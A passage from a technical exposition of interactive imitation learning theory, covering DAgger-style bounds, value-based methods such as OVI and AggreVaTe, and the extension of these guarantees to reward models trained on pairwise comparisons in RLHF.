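The result assumes that ln|Π| does not grow with T, which is reasonable if the same network chooses the action at every step, as in nearly all applied work. With a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to T and cloning's bound again grows as T², while DAgger's stays proportional to uT. The |S|T²/n lower bound applies to this case. The result also assumes that the class contains the expert. If it does not, the bound for ordinary cloning again includes a term of T² times the best error rate the class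 can achieve.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training learners with the same architecture as the expert. They rescaled the learner's shortfall so that the expert's total reward stayed constant. The rescaled shortfall did not grow with the horizon for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences needing a more complex expert.

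### Counting labels instead of trajectories

Throughout this analysis, one sample is a whole trajectory, so a DAgger episode with expert labels on all T states counts the same as one demonstration. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the episode, asks the expert for the action there and updates at once. After N rounds, and so N labels, its extra cost is at most

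uT(ln|Π| + 2 ln(1/δ))/N

under the same assumptions about the expert. In the example above, the 1000 demonstrations contained 100,000 labelled states and gave a bound of 8.5. With 100,000 labels and u = 1, STAGGER's bound is 0.013.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound of order T/n, because STAGGER runs 100,000 episodes to use those labels. STAGGER saves expert time, but the learner still has to do a lot of driving. Labelling all T states of an episode wastes effort because one policy produced them all, and the learner cannot adjust until the whole batch has been labelled. Li and Zhang compare this to online learning with delayed feedback, which requires a factor of T more labels.

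An interactive label may take more effort than a step of demonstration, since the expert has to make sense of a situation they didn't create. If it takes C times as much effort, STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u, which is 100 in the example. The saving looks much smaller in practice. On several of four simulated robot tasks with T = 1000, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, but it gained less on the easier tasks.

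Developers often already have some demonstrations. A second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every policy that contradicts a demonstration and then queries as before. Its guarantee is not much worse than that of using demonstrations or queries alone, and Li and Zhang construct a problem where combining the two needs a smaller total budget than using either alone.

### Learning the expert's values without its policy

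All the bounds in the last two subsections require a class that contains the expert, which is hard to guarantee when a small model learns from a large one. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example where interaction helps because this requirement is hard to meet. The expert's first move follows a complicated random rule, but correcting a poor first move is simple. An offline learner, which has only a fixed set of demonstrations, has to learn the complicated rule. A learner using DAgger can make a poor first move and learn the correction at the state it reaches.

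Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*. They assume that the learner can represent the expert's value function, which is Q(s, a) from DAgger's proof with reward in place of cost. The expert's policy may be much harder to represent. Suppose the kart can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, and the expert chooses a side based on the pattern of clouds in the background. A learner that copies the policy has to represent how the choice depends on the clouds, but the value function is simpler because it gives both sides the same value. Viano and colleagues construct a family of problems with irrelevant noise in the observations, where any class containing all the experts' policies is exponentially large but a two-dimensional class contains all their value functions.

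#### How the algorithm uses expert actions

The algorithm, called OVI, starts from the telescoping sum in DAgger's proof. The learner's shortfall is the sum over steps of the average of

Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, learner's action)

over the states the learner reaches. DAgger's proof replaces each difference by u times the chance of disagreement, and so charges the learner for passing the obstacle on the other side. OVI works on the difference itself, although it never observes Q.

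Like forward training, OVI learns a separate policy for each step, from expert actions in the states its earlier policies reach. At each step, it alternates between two operations:

1. From the class of candidate value functions, pick the one that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over the current policy's.
2. Multiply the probability of each action by e^(ηQ), where Q is the function just picked and η is a small step size, and rescale so the probabilities add up to 1.

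Once no candidate value function gives the expert a large advantage, the true one doesn't either, because it is among the candidates. The number of expert queries depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions and not on the policy class. It also grows as T⁵ times the fourth power of the largest total reward. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the total can reach T, so the number of queries grows as T⁹. The theorem therefore shows that learning is possible in principle, but it can't be used to estimate how many queries a long task would take.

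#### Why demonstrations are not enough

Offline learners cannot match this. Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems with only two candidate value functions, where any offline method needs a number of trajectories proportional to the number of states. Methods that derive their policy from value functions alone can fail even with unlimited demonstrations. Suppose two first moves are equally good as long as the expert makes the second move, and the expert always picks the same first move. The learner sees that their values are equal and picks the other move half the time. It then faces a state that appears in no demonstration, and if it guesses between two actions there, it fails in a quarter of all episodes. The theorem gives a shortfall of at least 1/4 however much data there is. A single query in the missing state would show the learner which action is correct.

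Knowing the reward function is weaker than knowing the value function, because the value function also reflects where actions lead. Viano and colleagues prove that this difference matters at T = 2. In their construction, any interactive method needs on the order of |S|/α rounds to get within α of the expert, even though rewards and transitions are deterministic, the expert is optimal, and the learner knows the reward function exactly. The learner knows which final states are good but not which first move leads to them, and it has to find that out separately for each starting state. This problem does not arise at T = 1, where Joshi and colleagues (2026) had already shown that being able to represent the reward is enough.

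This table summarizes the results for T > 1. "Yes" means the amount of data need not grow with the number of states.

| What the learner can represent | Demonstrations only | Queries on its own states |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes |
| The expert's policy | Yes | Yes |

The lower bound for rewards does not apply to text generation, where the transitions are known because choosing a token appends it to the text. The difficulty is computational. With only a reward for complete responses, the method of Joshi and colleagues has to search all possible responses for the best one, and their number grows exponentially with length. A value function for partial responses breaks the search into one choice per token. Viano and colleagues take this as an argument for process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, but leave open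 whether OVI works for language models in practice.

#### Small networks

Their experiments varied the size of the learner's network on four standard control tasks. The expert had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had two hidden layers of 2 to 64 units. Offline methods received 10 expert trajectories and interactive ones 10 rounds of labels, with 50 random seeds each. At width 64, behaviour cloning and DAgger both did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the network shrank, while OVI performed well even at width 2. SPOIL, an offline method based on value functions, generally deteriorated faster than OVI, so neither interaction nor value functions alone seem to be enough.

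These tasks include the cart-and-pole problem, which Spencer and colleagues classed as easy, but it is no longer easy when the learner is too small to copy the expert. The version of OVI in the experiments used one policy for all steps, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. In a separate artificial problem with many equally good policies, OVI's reward approached the expert's much faster than DAgger's. OVI's trajectories stayed as different from the expert's as they were at the start, while DAgger's became more similar.

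### When the expert gives probabilities

A language model acting as the expert can supply a probability for every possible next token instead of a single action, so the learner needs a way to measure its distance from a distribution. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, study the case where the expert is the same model as the learner with extra information in its prompt, such as an error log or a correct solution. They use forward cross-entropy, the average of −ln π(a|s) over actions drawn from the expert in states the learner visits, where π is the learner's policy. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) points out that minimizing this loss is DAgger's supervised step with probabilities as labels, provided the learner keeps the data from earlier rounds.

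The common alternative is reverse KL, the average of ln(π(a|s)/π*(a|s)) over actions drawn from the learner. Both losses are smallest when the learner matches the expert, but they can change the learner in different ways before it does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small step to reduce reverse KL can lower the reward even when the expert is clearly better than the learner. The table shows an example of the kind they describe, with a step size of 0.01. It uses natural-gradient steps, which measure a change by its effect on the action probabilities.

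| Response | Reward | Learner | Expert | After reverse KL | After forward cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.588 | 0.594 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.300 | 0.490 | 0.308 | 0.302 |
| Average reward | | 0.400 | 0.505 | 0.398 | 0.401 |

The learner produces the mediocre response 60 times as often as the expert does. Reverse KL weights each response by the logarithm of its learner-to-expert probability ratio, so it mostly lowers the probability of the mediocre response, and much of the freed probability goes to the bad one. Forward cross-entropy moves every probability the same fraction of the way towards the expert's, so the reward rises by that fraction of the gap. The proof covers small steps with the distribution of states held fixed, and it requires that the policy class can move in the expert's direction. A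 separate guarantee for the full training loop again depends on recoverability and finite coverage coefficients.

On science questions, DistIL reached an average accuracy of 76.1% after five hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, against 73.0% for a method that uses reverse KL. The choice of loss may not explain the whole difference, because DistIL also accounts for how each token affects later disagreement with the expert, and the other method does not. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares forward and reverse KL more directly, with the same learner, expert, data and random seed. Forward KL, which differs from forward cross-entropy only by a constant the learner cannot change, scored higher at most checkpoints, though this was a single comparison on one dataset.

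Forward cross-entropy is also more practical because it needs only samples from the expert, and a person provides one by naming an action. Reverse KL needs the expert's action probabilities, which a person cannot supply.

### Which gains need an expert action

DAgger, STAGGER and OVI all rely on the fact that an expert's action label for a state lets the learner compute the loss there of every policy in its class, including policies that nobody has run. A comparison of two actions proposed by the learner does not directly score a policy that would do something else. Forward cross-entropy also needs expert actions, because it averages over samples from the expert, and such a comparison does not provide one.

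Other gains depend less on the form of the label. Visiting the learner's own states exposes the situations it has to handle, whatever question it then asks about them. STAGGER labels one state and updates immediately, which would also work with comparisons, although its proof would not cover them. Foster and colleagues describe a further gain from exploration, in a problem where one state reveals which of two experts is the right one. The expert never visits that state and nothing in DAgger directs the learner there, but a learner that seeks it out needs only a few episodes.

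An expert's values can be more useful labels than its actions. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem where a learner that observes the expert's values at the states it visits succeeds within a few episodes. Learners that see only the expert's actions need far more episodes if they are restricted to the paper's policy class. A labeller gives partial information about these values by comparing two actions according to what would happen if the expert took over afterwards.

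Comparisons based on reward alone are weaker. In the two-step lower bound of Viano and colleagues, the learner knows the reward function exactly, so it could work out how a labeller would rank any trajectories it has seen. Adding any number of such comparisons would not reduce the rounds it needs.

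## The proof for learned models, applied to a reward model

One way to carry DAgger's proof over to comparisons is to make the reward model the learner and derive the policy from it. A comparison of two responses can score every reward model in a class, because each model predicts which response the labeller will pick, but it can't score every policy. Ross and Bagnell (2012) gave a proof of this kind for models of a system's dynamics in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

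### Learning the dynamics and planning in them

Suppose nobody can say how the kart should steer, but the programmer knows the cost of every action in every state. The dynamics, meaning where each action takes the kart, are still unknown. Control engineers fit a model of the dynamics to recorded transitions and then plan, which means computing the policy that would have the lowest cost if the model were right. They often work in rounds, running the policy and refitting the model on all the transitions recorded so far. Abbeel and Ng proved in 2005 that such a loop finds a policy as good as the expert who gave the first demonstrations, but their proof requires a model class that contains the true dynamics. Ross and Bagnell wanted a guarantee without that condition.

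They start with a batch method that goes through the steps only once. It records transitions at states and actions from an exploration distribution ν, such as an expert's driving, then fits the model and plans. The model's error at a given state and action is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, and ε is the average of this error under ν. Ross and Bagnell discount later costs instead of ending the episode at step T, so T here stands for the effective horizon, 1/(1 − discount factor). If each step costs between 0 and 1, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

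J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + planning error + T(T − 1) × (Ĉ + C)/2 × ε

for every comparator policy π′. The planning error is the amount by which π′ beats π̂ inside the model. C is the comparator's coverage coefficient and Ĉ is the learned policy's, both measured against ν over pairs of states and actions.

No method can avoid C, since no method can be expected to match a policy that spends its time where there are few data. Ĉ, by contrast, depends on π̂, which the developer doesn't know in advance, so the developer has to allow for any policy the planner might return. The planner also tends to make Ĉ large. Where ν has few data, the model may greatly underestimate the cost, and the planner then steers the policy towards those regions. Overoptimisation of a reward model works the same way. A uniform ν limits this problem, but both coefficients can still be as large as the number of state–action pairs.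 Ross and Bagnell construct examples where the batch bound holds with equality, so a better proof could not remove Ĉ.

Their remedy is DAgger's. In each round, the program plans a policy π_n in the current model and collects new transitions, half of them from ν and half from running π_n. It adds these to all the earlier ones and refits. Write err(·) for the model's average error under a given distribution. The proof needs the sum of err(π_n) and err(π′). By the definition of coverage, err(π′) is at most C × err(ν), and C is never below 1, so

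err(π_n) + err(π′) ≤ C × [err(π_n) + err(ν)] = 2C × err(half-and-half mixture).

The error on the mixture is what a no-regret learner keeps low. Averaged over the rounds, the cost of the policies therefore satisfies

average J(π_n) ≤ J(π′) + average planning error + T(T − 1) × C × (hindsight error + average regret).

If the learner minimises log loss, the last bracket becomes √(2 × (hindsight error + average regret)), with both terms in log loss.

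The aggregated bound depends on C but not on Ĉ. Suppose the learned policy spends half its time in a state at the track's edge that gets only one in 1000 samples from ν. Ĉ is then at least 500, while a good comparator might have C = 2. With Ĉ = 500, the batch bound multiplies the model's error by 251, and the aggregated bound multiplies it by 2. The aggregated version also did better in Ross and Bagnell's helicopter simulations.

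The half of the data drawn from ν makes the comparator's coefficient finite. If all the data came from the learned policies, the model could be badly wrong about a good route that none of them takes, and nothing would lead the planner to try it.

Aggregation removes the mismatch between training data and use, but the bound still has a factor of T(T − 1), which is 9900 at T = 100, instead of the linear dependence on the horizon in DAgger's original theorem. The factor remains because a wrong prediction at one step can throw off the predicted cost of every later step, and no expert takes over to limit the damage.

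### The same argument for comparisons

When a language model's whole response counts as one action, there are no dynamics to learn, and the unknown is the reward. Ross and Bagnell's theorem doesn't cover this case. The bound below follows a similar derivation, combining steps that later papers on RLHF use separately.

In round i, the developer fits a reward model r_i to all earlier comparisons and trains a policy π_i to score well on it. For each new prompt, the developer draws one response from π_i and one from ν, and the labeller picks the better one. Suppose the labeller's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with true reward r*, and that the rewards of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most R under both r* and r_i. V(π) is a policy's average true reward.

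The first step splits the gap between the comparator and the current policy. If e_i(y) = r*(x, y) − r_i(x, y) is the model's error on response y, then

V(π′) − V(π_i) = [score of π′ on r_i − score of π_i on r_i] + average of [e_i(y′) − e_i(y)],

where y′ comes from π′ and y from π_i. The first bracket is the planning error, and it is zero or negative if training found the policy that scores best on r_i. The second is the error in the model's predicted difference between two rewards. Any constant that the model adds to every reward for a prompt cancels, so it doesn't matter that comparisons leave this constant undetermined. Song and colleagues split the gap in the same way for fixed datasets.

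Next comes a change of distribution. The labelled pairs contain a response from π_i, as the formula requires, but the other response comes from ν and not from π′. If C is the comparator's coverage coefficient, the average of any non-negative quantity over π′ is at most C times its average over ν. Applying this to the squared error gives

average error on pairs from (π′, π_i) ≤ √(C × mean squared error on pairs from (ν, π_i)).

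The labels reveal preference probabilities and not rewards, so the proof has to convert one into the other. The slope of the logistic function at z is 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)). It is smallest at the ends of the range, where it equals 1/κ with

κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

If the model's preference probability is off by p, its reward difference is therefore off by at most κp. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses the same lower limit on the slope.

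The last conversion is from probabilities to log loss. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected log loss is the entropy of the labeller's choice, which no model can reduce, plus the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities. This divergence is the excess log loss. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared error in the probability is at most half the excess log loss. For example, if the labeller prefers one response with probability 0.73 and the model predicts 0.50, the squared error is 0.053 and half the excess log loss is 0.055.

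Together, these steps bound the gap in round i by the planning error plus κ√(C × excess log loss/2). The average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average, and the average excess log loss is the hindsight error ε_N plus the average regret γ_N, both now for reward models. So

average gap ≤ average planning error + κ√(C(ε_N + γ_N)/2).

The proof does not require the class of reward models to contain r*. Like DAgger's first bound, it treats each round's loss as known exactly. With a finite number of comparisons, the martingale argument from DAgger's proof adds a sampling term to ε_N + γ_N that falls as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The bound on the gap depends on the square root of this sum, so halving the sampling term's contribution takes 16 times as many comparisons, unless a finer analysis of log loss improves the rate.

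The main theorem in *REBEL* (2024), which presents a method for training language models on reward differences, is a close precedent. Each pair again has one response from the current policy and one from a base distribution. The best policy in the sequence falls short of any comparator by at most the order of √(1/N) + √(Cε), where ε is the mean squared error in fitting reward differences. The bound has no κ because the learner receives the reward differences as numbers. If the first response comes from a source other than the current policy, the bound has a second coefficient for how well that source covers the current policy.

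*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds for all comparators at once, including those outside the learner's class, but the guarantee still includes a coefficient for how well the base model covers each comparator. With smaller optimisation errors, the final policy can compete with comparators that the base model covers less well.

### What the logistic curve costs

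The table shows how κ grows with R. The last column gives the excess log loss at which the bound guarantees an average gap of one tenth of R, with C = 10 and no planning error. For scale, a model that rates two responses equally when their rewards differ by 1 has an excess log loss of 0.11 on that pair.

| Largest reward difference R | Chance the labeller picks the better response at that difference | κ | Excess log loss needed |
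|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 5.1 | 0.00008 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 9.5 | 0.00009 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 150 | 0.000002 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 | 0.0000000004 |

These numbers show that the link between loss and performance is weaker than in DAgger's theorem, though they can't be used to plan a labelling budget. In DAgger's theorem, halving the error rate halves the bound on extra cost, whereas here the excess log loss must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on the gap. If the reward range is large, even a tiny loss can be uninformative about performance.

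Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that the exponential growth is a weakness of existing algorithms, not just of their analysis. They trace it to comparisons between responses of very different quality. Suppose response P is better than a poor response from ν by 5, and response Q is better than it by 4. The labeller prefers P to the poor response with probability 0.993 and Q with probability 0.982. Because these probabilities are so close, it takes many labels to learn that P is better than Q. When the labeller compares P with Q directly, they prefer P with probability 0.73. Measured by KL divergence, each direct comparison provides about 23 times as much evidence against a model that underrates P by 1 as a comparison of P with the poor response does.

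This makes ν hard to choose. It has to cover a good comparator, but if most of its responses are poor, the labeller will nearly always prefer the policy's response and the labels will provide little information. An exploration distribution close to a good policy would avoid both problems, and Ross and Bagnell recommend one for their setting too. SE-POPO, the algorithm in the 2025 paper, takes its second response from an earlier version of the policy, which it replaces periodically. As long as the current response's reward exceeds this opponent's by at most 1, converting a difference in win rates into a difference in rewards introduces a factor of 20 times the reward range instead of an exponential one.

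### What a fixed dataset would add

Now suppose the developer collects all the comparisons once, with both responses from ν, and trains a policy π̂ on the resulting reward model. The change of distribution has to be made twice, from π′ to ν and from π̂ to ν, and the bound becomes

gap ≤ planning error + κ√(C × Ĉ × excess log loss/2).

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) therefore defines a comparison dataset's coverage for a pair of policies instead of a single policy. A finer argument measures each response's error separately, relative to the average error under ν. It gives a bound of κ × (√C + √Ĉ)/2 × √(excess log loss), which has the same form as the batch bound for dynamics. With the kart example's values of C = 2 and Ĉ = 500, the bound is about 12 × κ√(excess log loss), compared with 1 × κ√(excess log loss) when one response in each pair comes from the current policy.

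Zhu and colleagues give an example with four responses where poor coverage does harm. The reward model has two weights, w₁ and w₂.

| Response | Reward in the model | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₁ + w₂ | −0.9 | n − 1 with response 2 |
| 2 | w₁ | −1 | n − 1 with response 1, one with response 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | One with response 2 |
| 4 | w₂ | 0.1 | None |

The many comparisons of responses 1 and 2 determine w₂ accurately. That is enough to compare response 4, the best of the four, with response 3, even though no labeller ever sees response 4, so in this sense the data cover the comparator well. But only one comparison, between responses 2 and 3, gives information about w₁. With probability 0.27, the labeller prefers response 2 in that comparison, and the fitted w₁ is positive although its true value is −1. The reward model then rates response 1 above response 4, and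 a policy that follows it loses one unit of reward. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 however large n is. In the aggregated loop, the policy would propose response 1, and if ν supplied response 3 to compare it with, the labeller would prefer response 3 about 71% of the time. A few such comparisons would correct w₁.

Pessimism is another way to avoid dependence on Ĉ. A pessimistic method subtracts more from a response's estimated reward when the data contain less information about it, which makes the policy less likely to choose poorly covered responses. In Zhu and colleagues' example, this makes the loss shrink as 1/√n. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a similar contrast on fixed data. The bound for a policy that simply maximises the learned reward depends on how well the data cover all the policies the model class could produce, while the bound for a pessimistic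 policy depends only on how well they cover the comparator. Under misspecification, however, a pessimistic method requires a rough estimate in advance of how badly the best model in the class fits, and a worst-case estimate may be too crude to be useful. An aggregating method works without this estimate but requires fresh labels.

### Three possible responses

An example with one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C, shows why aggregation corrects some errors but not others. The true rewards of A and B are 0 and 1, and the reward model has learned both correctly. The distribution ν gives A and B probability 1/2 each and C probability 0, so the coverage coefficient is 2 for a comparator that always answers B and infinite for one that always answers C. The policy chooses the response with the highest learned reward.

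| | True reward of C | Model's reward for C | Policy's response | Average excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C underrated | 2 | −1 | B | 0 |
| C overrated | −1 | 2 | C | 0.92 |

When the model underrates C, the policy answers B, and every comparison is between B and either A or another B. The model predicts that the labeller will prefer B to A with probability 0.73, which is exactly right, so no other model could do better on these comparisons and the reward model's regret is zero in every round. Yet the policy loses 1 unit of reward per round by not answering C, or 1000 units over 1000 rounds. This doesn't violate the bound, because C's coefficient is infinite and the bound therefore places no limit on the loss.

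If the model instead overrates C, the policy answers C, and the labeller compares it with A and B. The model predicts that C will win 88% of the time against A and 73% of the time against B, but the true figures are 27% and 12%. This error increases the loss, so refitting lowers C's reward, and the policy soon returns to B, which is the best response in this case. Training a policy on a reward model is in effect a search for responses the model rates highly, so it reveals when a response is overrated but not when one is underrated.

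The reward model can come to underrate C even from an ordinary starting point. Suppose the policy tries C when C is the best response. The labeller still prefers B to C 27% of the time, and if the first few comparisons favour B, the refitted model may rank C below B. The policy then stops producing C, so no later comparison can correct the mistake. If ν gave C a probability of 0.01, the coverage coefficient would be 100. About 10 in every 1000 comparisons would then compare C with B, and the labeller would choose C in most of them.

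Taking both responses from the policy can be even worse. In the online loop that Chen and colleagues describe in their monograph, the current policy supplies both responses. If it always gives response B, the labeller compares B with itself. Every reward model then predicts a probability of one half and has the same log loss, ln 2. Regret and hindsight error are both zero, even if B is the worst response. So such a loop learns only through the policy's randomness. A KL penalty preserves some of this randomness because, when rewards are bounded, it keeps each response's probability within a constant factor of its probability under the reference policy. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses this fact in its proofs.

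An expert asked for the right response to this prompt would name C, even if neither the policy nor ν had produced it. Developers who use comparisons often have no such expert, but they may have one for some prompts, and they can add that expert's answers to ν. *REBEL* lists human-written responses among the possible base distributions, and Ross and Bagnell suggest using expert demonstrations to explore a system's dynamics. Demonstrations used this way don't have to be perfect, as long as the labeller sees the good responses often enough.

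### The seven assumptions again

The conditions behind DAgger's theorem fare differently once a reward model takes the policy's place and whole responses are single actions.

1. Labels on visited states: weakened. The labeller can judge any pair that the policy and ν produce, and these labels are enough to compute the loss of every reward model in the class. They don't identify the best response unless it is in the pair.

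2. A loss that upper-bounds disagreement: weakened. Log loss limits the error in reward differences only through κ and a square root, and only if the labeller's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

3. Convexity: holds for reward models that are linear in their weights. Zhu and colleagues show that the log loss is then strongly convex, but only in the directions that the comparisons cover. Ross and Bagnell note that no-regret methods exist for many convex classes, usually with average regret of order 1/√N and in the best cases nearly 1/N. Neural networks fall outside the proof, as they do in DAgger. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that more data does not shrink, and they leave open whether anyone can remove it.

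4. Low hindsight error: holds in the same form, with one advantage and one drawback. If the class contains r*, the hindsight error is zero even though the labeller chooses at random, because excess log loss leaves the randomness out. For the same reason, a developer can't read it off the training loss.

5. Recoverability: not needed at T = 1, where a single bad response loses at most R. The condition becomes relevant again if the labeller judges single steps of a longer task.

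6. A fixed, competent expert: changed. The labeller has to be consistent but need not be able to do the task. DAgger's learner is measured against the expert, while here the policy can compete with any comparator that ν covers, including one far better than the labeller. In return, r* is whatever reward explains the labeller's choices. If labellers reliably prefer confident wrong answers, the guarantee is about producing those.

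7. A way to pick a good policy: partly lost. Ross and colleagues can test each policy against the expert's labels on its own states, and Ross and Bagnell's program knows the true costs. With comparisons, nobody observes r*, and the learned reward is a poor judge because each policy was trained to score well on it. Choosing a policy at random from the sequence still works, since the bound is on the average gap. Ross and Bagnell show that the last policy is nearly as good as the average one if the policies' distributions settle down, but nothing guarantees that they will.

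The proof also requires that ν cover a good comparator and that reinforcement learning find a policy that scores close to the best on each reward model. DAgger needs neither condition, because the expert's label gives a good action and the learner only has to copy it.

### When no reward model fits

As with DAgger, either Ross and Bagnell's loop finds good policies or no model in the class fits the aggregate data well. With the batch method, it can also happen that a model fits its training data well but the policy planned in it is still bad.

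If planning succeeds, the reward-model bound has the same structure for comparators that ν covers. Suppose that R = 1, C = 10 and the best reward model in the class has an excess log loss of 0.001 on the comparisons pooled across all rounds. Even with no regret and no planning error, the bound stays at 0.36, more than a third of the largest possible gap, however long training continues. If a richer class reduced the excess to 0.00001, the bound would be 0.036.

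Misspecification also makes the share of exploration data matter. A model that cannot fit all its data will fit most of it and fit the rest poorly. Ross and Bagnell therefore balance ν and the learned policies evenly in every round, whereas Abbeel and Ng used the expert only in the first. If a developer likewise collects varied comparisons only in the first round and afterwards compares only the current policy's responses, the varied comparisons make up 2% of the data after 50 rounds of equal size. A misspecified reward model can then get them wrong with little increase in its total loss. Putting one response from ν in every pair prevents this.

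The two outcomes are harder to tell apart when the labels are comparisons than when they are a deterministic expert's actions. If a labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model on pairs whose rewards differ by 1, even a perfect reward model has a log loss of 0.58. A loss of 0.60 could therefore mean an excess of 0.02, or no excess on pairs whose rewards are slightly closer. Labelling the same pairs several times would estimate the randomness in the labels, but only if the labellers share one reward function, because otherwise their disagreement can't be distinguished from noise.

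## Guarantees when the expert compares single actions

The guarantee for learned reward models requires a small planning error and an exploration distribution that covers a good policy. Neither is necessary if an expert compares two actions in a single state by their long-run value, meaning the total reward if the learner took the action and the expert then finished the episode. DAgger's guarantee then holds almost unchanged, and the learner can outperform the expert, but the expert has to make a harder judgement.

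### Counting cost instead of disagreement

The theory began with measured costs. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, and Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that this can favour a terrible policy. Suppose a learner drives along a cliff for T = 100 steps and must choose between two policies. The first drives off the cliff at step 1. At the bottom, both the policy and the expert would go straight on, so they disagree in only one of the 100 steps. The second stays on the road but disagrees with the expert in five steps, each of which adds 0.1 to the total cost. When each policy is evaluated on the states it visits, the first has the lower DAgger loss, 0.01 against 0.05, but it adds about 100 to the total cost, while the second adds 0.5.

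Ross and Bagnell's algorithm AggreVaTe, short for Aggregate Values to Imitate, learns from costs instead. It runs episodes that the learner starts and the expert finishes, which were only a thought experiment in DAgger's proof. The learner acts until a randomly chosen step and tries some action there, and then the expert takes over until the end. The program records the cost from that step onwards, called the cost-to-go, as an estimate of Q(s, a). It adds this record to all earlier ones and fits a policy that picks actions with a low cost-to-go.

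The telescoping sum from DAgger's proof gives an exact equation, known as the performance-difference lemma:

J(π) − J(π*) = T × average of [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π*(s))] over states s drawn from d_π.

Like OVI, AggreVaTe works on these brackets directly instead of counting disagreements. Its guarantee is

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T(ε_N + γ_N),

plus a term for the expert's share of the driving that vanishes as N grows. The hindsight error and average regret are now in units of cost-to-go, so the factor u drops out.

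A bracket can also be negative. Suppose the expert brakes needlessly at 20 bends per lap, at a cost of 0.1 each time. A policy that copies the expert except for this braking has a bracket of −0.1 at each of those bends and a total cost 2 below the expert's. DAgger would count 20 disagreements. But AggreVaTe finds only improvements that lower the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For example, if a shortcut needs two unusual turns in a row and the expert would undo the first, the recorded cost makes the first turn look like a mistake.

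An expert who is much better than the learner causes a different problem. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe road lead to the same goal. The expert drives the narrow road easily, so the expert's cost-to-go there is low, and AggreVaTe trains the learner to take it. If no policy in the class can stay on that road, the learner eventually falls, even though some policy in the class could have taken the safe road. The theorem still holds, but ε_N is so large that the bound is too loose to be useful.

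In their alternative, the learner's own policy finishes the episodes, starting from states drawn from an exploration distribution. The bound then includes the product of T, the largest cost-to-go, and the distance between the exploration distribution and the distribution of the comparator's states. With T = 100 and costs of up to 1 per step, a distance of 0.001 adds 10 to the bound.

AggreVaTe also gets only one cost estimate from each episode, while DAgger gets T labels. If the program explores actions uniformly and fits the costs by least squares, the bound on added cost is 2T√A times the square root of the regression error, where A is the number of actions. With four actions and T = 100, the regression error must be below about 0.000006 for the bound to be under 1. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and then using AggreVaTe to refine the result.

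### Learning from comparisons instead of costs

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) shows that the learner needs neither the costs nor the expert's actions. From here on, Q stands for long-run reward, so higher is better. When asked to compare actions a and b in state s, the expert prefers a with probability σ(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)). This is the Bradley-Terry model with long-run value in place of reward, although the theory also allows some other functions in place of σ.

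Their first algorithm, AURORA, handles problems with a single step, known as contextual bandits. It starts with a class of preference functions, each of which gives a value for Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) in every state and for every pair of actions. One of them has to be correct. Each round has five steps:

1. Keep every function whose predictions for past questions are close to those of an online regression method trained on the answers. The total squared difference must be at most a threshold β.
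2. For the current state, list the action that each remaining function ranks highest. These are the candidates.
3. If there is only one candidate, play it without asking the expert.
4. Otherwise, draw two candidates at random and ask the expert which is better.
5. Give the answer to the regression method.

Suppose two functions remain when the kart reaches a bend, and they correspond to these values.

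| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second function | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The candidates are straight and right, and AURORA never queries the expert about left. The first function scores straight 0.1 higher than right and the second scores it 0.2 lower, so they differ by 0.3 on this pair. This difference, called the width, is an upper limit on what the learner can lose by playing either candidate.

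AURORA adds up the widths over all rounds in which it asks the expert. While the sum is below √(AN/β), it draws both actions uniformly from the candidates. The draws are independent, so with two candidates about half of the questions compare an action with itself and give no information. Once the sum passes the threshold, AURORA draws actions with lower predicted values less often. An action predicted to be worse than the best by g gets probability 1/(A + γg), where γ = √(AN/β), and the best action gets the remainder. With A = 3 and γ = 100, an action with g = 0.2 gets probability of about 0.04.

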